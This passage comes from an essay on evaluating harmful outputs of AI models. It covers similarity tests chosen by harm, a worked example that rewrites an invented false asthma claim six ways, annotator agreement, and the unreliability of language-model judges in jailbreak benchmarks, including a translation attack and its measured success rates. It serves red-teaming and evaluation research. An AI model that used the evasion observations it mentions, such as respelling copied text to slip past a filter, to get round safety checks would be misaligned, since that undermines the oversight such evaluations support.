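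An evaluation should compare outputs by the feature that carries the harm, even if another feature is easier to measure. Other features cause both kinds of error, as when a hash matches an innocent holiday selfie and misses a regenerated deepfake. People also adapt to tests. A filter that blocked exact runs of words still let a model produce copies with changed spelling and punctuation. To evade a test based on what carries the harm, people have to give up at least some of the harm.

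| Harm | What must stay the same | What may vary | Suitable test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing a known abuse image | The picture | File format, size, small edits | Perceptual hash | Misses newly generated images |
| Sexual deepfake | The person, and the sexual content | Pose, room, lighting | Face comparison plus a separate test for sexual content | Matches lookalikes and consensual images |
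| Defamation or a false health claim | The message, and that the text asserts it | Wording, language, layout | Entailment | Mistakes a denial, quotation or joke for the claim |
| Copyright infringement | Original expression | Format, medium, some of the wording | Text overlap, then a comparison of plot or characters | Counts common elements as copying |
| Leak of private or hazardous knowledge | The answer someone could use | Wording, language, route to the answer | Keywords or entailment, with many questions and repeated samples | Treats a lucky guess as knowledge |
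| Toxin or malware | The damaging effect | Sequence or code | Similarity search plus predicted or observed function | Misses designs unlike any known ones |

The right test also depends on whether the evaluator wants to find variants or count them. One-way entailment is enough to find repetitions of a false claim. A post that repeats the claim and adds a new lie still spreads the first one, even though the claim doesn't entail the whole post. Two-way entailment is better for counting distinct messages because it puts that post in its own group.

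### A health claim rewritten six ways

Choosing the respect of comparison still leaves the threshold and the hard cases. An evaluator can settle them in six steps:

1. Write down what must stay the same and what may vary.
2. Collect variant pairs and contrast pairs, and ask several people to label them independently.
3. Report how well those people agree.
4. Set the threshold on some of the pairs and measure the errors on others.
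5. Publish both error rates and work out what they mean for the expected share of variants.
6. Test chains of small edits.

Take an invented claim: "A Harvard study shows that copper bracelets cure asthma, so patients can stop using their inhalers." The harm comes from persuading people with asthma that a bracelet can replace their medicine. That message must stay the same, while the wording, the language and the supposed source may vary. Here are six rewrites:

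- **Paraphrase:** "People with asthma who wear copper bracelets no longer need their inhalers, according to Harvard researchers."
- **New source:** "A Yale study shows that copper bracelets cure asthma, so patients can stop using their inhalers."
- **Spanish:** "Un estudio de Harvard demuestra que las pulseras de cobre curan el asma, así que los pacientes pueden dejar de usar sus inhaladores."
- **Denial:** "No study shows that copper bracelets cure asthma, so patients should not stop using their inhalers."
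- **Other disease:** "A Harvard study shows that copper bracelets cure arthritis, so patients can stop using their painkillers."
- **Hedge:** "Copper bracelets may cure asthma, so some patients may not need their inhalers."

The table compares three tests. The last one asks only whether the new text implies that a copper bracelet can replace an inhaler.

| Version | Same harmful message? | Word overlap (J) | Two-way entailment with the original | Implies the core message |
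|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.23 | Probably | Yes |
| New source | Yes | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Spanish | Yes | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Denial | No | 0.68 | No | No |
| Other disease | No | 0.78 | No | No |
| Hedge | Disputed | 0.40 | No | Doubtful |

No threshold on word overlap can work here, because the denial and the arthritis claim both score higher than the paraphrase and the translation. With HarmBench's threshold of 0.6, the word-overlap test would match only one of the three clear variants and would wrongly match both contrast pairs. Two-way entailment misses the version with the new source, because a claim about a Yale study doesn't entail the same claim about a Harvard study. The core-message test gets all five clear cases right, provided the model applying it interprets them correctly.

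The arthritis claim could also harm people, but it is a different false claim and needs its own reference item. Whether the denial counts as the same claim depends on the purpose of the comparison. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which studies how people edit misinformation, treats a negated claim as the same claim because a fact-checker still has to verify the same thing. An evaluator of harm should treat the claim and its denial as a contrast pair, since a filter that matched both would delete the correction as well as the false claim.

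If labellers disagree about whether a hedged variant has the same message as the original, no similarity threshold can settle the question. If three out of five say it does, the evaluator could tighten the written rule, perhaps by counting a hedged variant as the same whenever a reader could take it as advice to stop using an inhaler. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the results both with and without the disputed cases.

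A common measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 90% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. But if each labels 95% of the pairs as different, chance alone gives 90.5%, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. Annotators also need to know the subject. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

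The fourth step can follow the method of Kazempourradi and colleagues, who set their fingerprint thresholds on half of the images that should match nothing and measured false matches on the other half. They also treated each source and its altered copies as one unit in their statistics, because those copies tend to succeed or fail together. All versions of the bracelet claim should therefore go into the same half. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 20 claims, the results may be closer to 20 independent observations than to 200.

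The contrast pairs need to be difficult. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches, so an evaluator who used only random pairs would get a misleadingly low error rate. The sample also needs to be large. Finding no false matches in 300 independent contrast pairs shows with 95% confidence only that the false-match rate is below about 1%.

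The fifth step matters because a larger share of matches are false when real variants are rare. Suppose the test catches 90% of variants and wrongly matches 2% of other texts. In a red-teaming exercise where half of the outputs repeat the claim, 98% of the test's matches are correct. On a platform where 1% of posts about asthma repeat the claim, only 31% of matches are correct.

In the last step, a model could gradually soften the claim from "cure asthma" to "feel pleasant to wear", through versions such as "relieve asthma" and "may relieve asthma". The evaluator runs the similarity test on each version against the original and asks people where the harmful message disappears. If most people say the fourth version but the test keeps matching until the ninth, it will flag harmless posts. A test that stops matching at the second version will miss slightly softened claims that are still harmful.

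### Judging every output by itself

Evaluators would not need a similarity test if they could judge each output by itself. This approach needs no reference item, so evaluators can catch the first deepfake or false claim before anyone has reported it. It also avoids chains of near matches, because it never compares two outputs. MLCommons and most red teams already work this way.

For some harms, it is better to judge each output on its own than to compare it with earlier ones. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, it doesn't matter whether they resemble earlier instructions. An evaluator could judge graphic violence the same way.

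Current classifiers miss many harmful images. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, turned news captions into harmful prompts and gave them to five open image models. People assessed 1,500 of the resulting images and found unsafe content in 46.0% of those from hate speech prompts and harmful stereotypes in 43.6% of those from stereotype prompts. Automated moderation tools were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed a substantial share of the harmful ones and could not effectively flag stereotypes or hate speech.

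Better classifiers will probably miss fewer harmful outputs, but they can't supply facts that the output doesn't contain. A sexual image doesn't show whether the woman in it consented, and a video accusing a dentist of stealing painkillers doesn't show whether she stole them. A reference item can supply the missing fact because a victim has already reported the item, or a court or fact-checker has already ruled on it. The evaluator then only has to decide whether the new output repeats the reference item, which is usually easier than investigating the facts.

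Judging outputs separately can't show that 100 harmful outputs contain only 12 distinct stories. An evaluation should first judge every output for harm, then use a similarity test to group the harmful ones and find variants that the harm test missed. If the similarity test flags an output that the harm test judged harmless, a person should review it.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Language-model judges can fail at either task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which judges handle well, so the result mainly shows that these judges can't reliably correct another judge's mistakes.

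The same study found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. An evaluator therefore can't replace human labels with a vote among several models, particularly if the models learned from similar data.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 harmless responses to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked an old Llama model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Every request counted as a success when they checked the responses for refusal phrases, but only half did when a language model judged the responses by StrongREJECT's criteria.

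In another of their tests, an attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by StrongREJECT's criteria. For one model, Nguyen and colleagues checked the 50 selected responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A sameness test could have caught these by comparing each response with the request.

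The measured success rate also depends on the threshold. Using a judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or above as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only 5.

Publishing a judge's error rates is good practice, but the rates have to fit the outputs it will judge. Maple and colleagues report that their judging system missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The usual correction is

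true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Under attack, the system flagged 18.65% of responses, so the formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or −42%, which is impossible for a share. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would flag at least that share of all responses. The error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark, perhaps because it contained more obvious refusals than the calibration set. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise estimates, and apparently nobody can correct those rates with the published error rates.

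Many of the judge models in these studies are old, and newer ones would probably do better. A strong model today would find the six health claims easy. Thousands of hedges, jokes and half-translations would be a harder test, and an evaluator can find out how well the model handles them only by checking a sample of its judgments against human labels.

### Objections to choosing the test by harm

The most serious objection is that evaluators could choose a definition that gives them the answer they want. A company wanting to report few repeated leaks could define "the same address" so narrowly that a paraphrase doesn't count. It would help to write the rule before seeing the results, and to also report the result under a second reasonable rule. If the number of repeated leaks rises from 3 to 40 under the second rule, readers will know how much the count depends on the definition. Wan and colleagues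 similarly suggest using more than one evaluator to compare models.

Some outputs are also harmful in several ways. The regenerated video of the dentist, for example, repeated the fake nudity but not the original false claim, so a single yes-or-no answer about whether it matched the original would be misleading. The evaluator should report the results of both tests, even though this makes the summary less tidy.

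Using a different test for each harm makes it harder to compare models with one overall number. MLCommons partly avoids this by using the same two scores for most categories and varying the rules for applying them. An evaluator could similarly report the share of variants each model produced for each harm, using that harm's own test. An average across harms would still mix mistakes of very different seriousness, so it shouldn't be the only published figure.

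If five people each label 200 pairs at a minute per pair, the work takes about 17 hours in total. Most laboratories can spare that time, but not every small research group that wants to test a dozen harms can.

Matching faces to detect deepfakes may be reasonable for measuring how often a model produces them but too invasive of privacy for removing them from a social network. A platform that compared every upload with the faces of known victims would be running face recognition on all its users. An evaluator testing a model needs to compare each image only with the person the prompt asked for.
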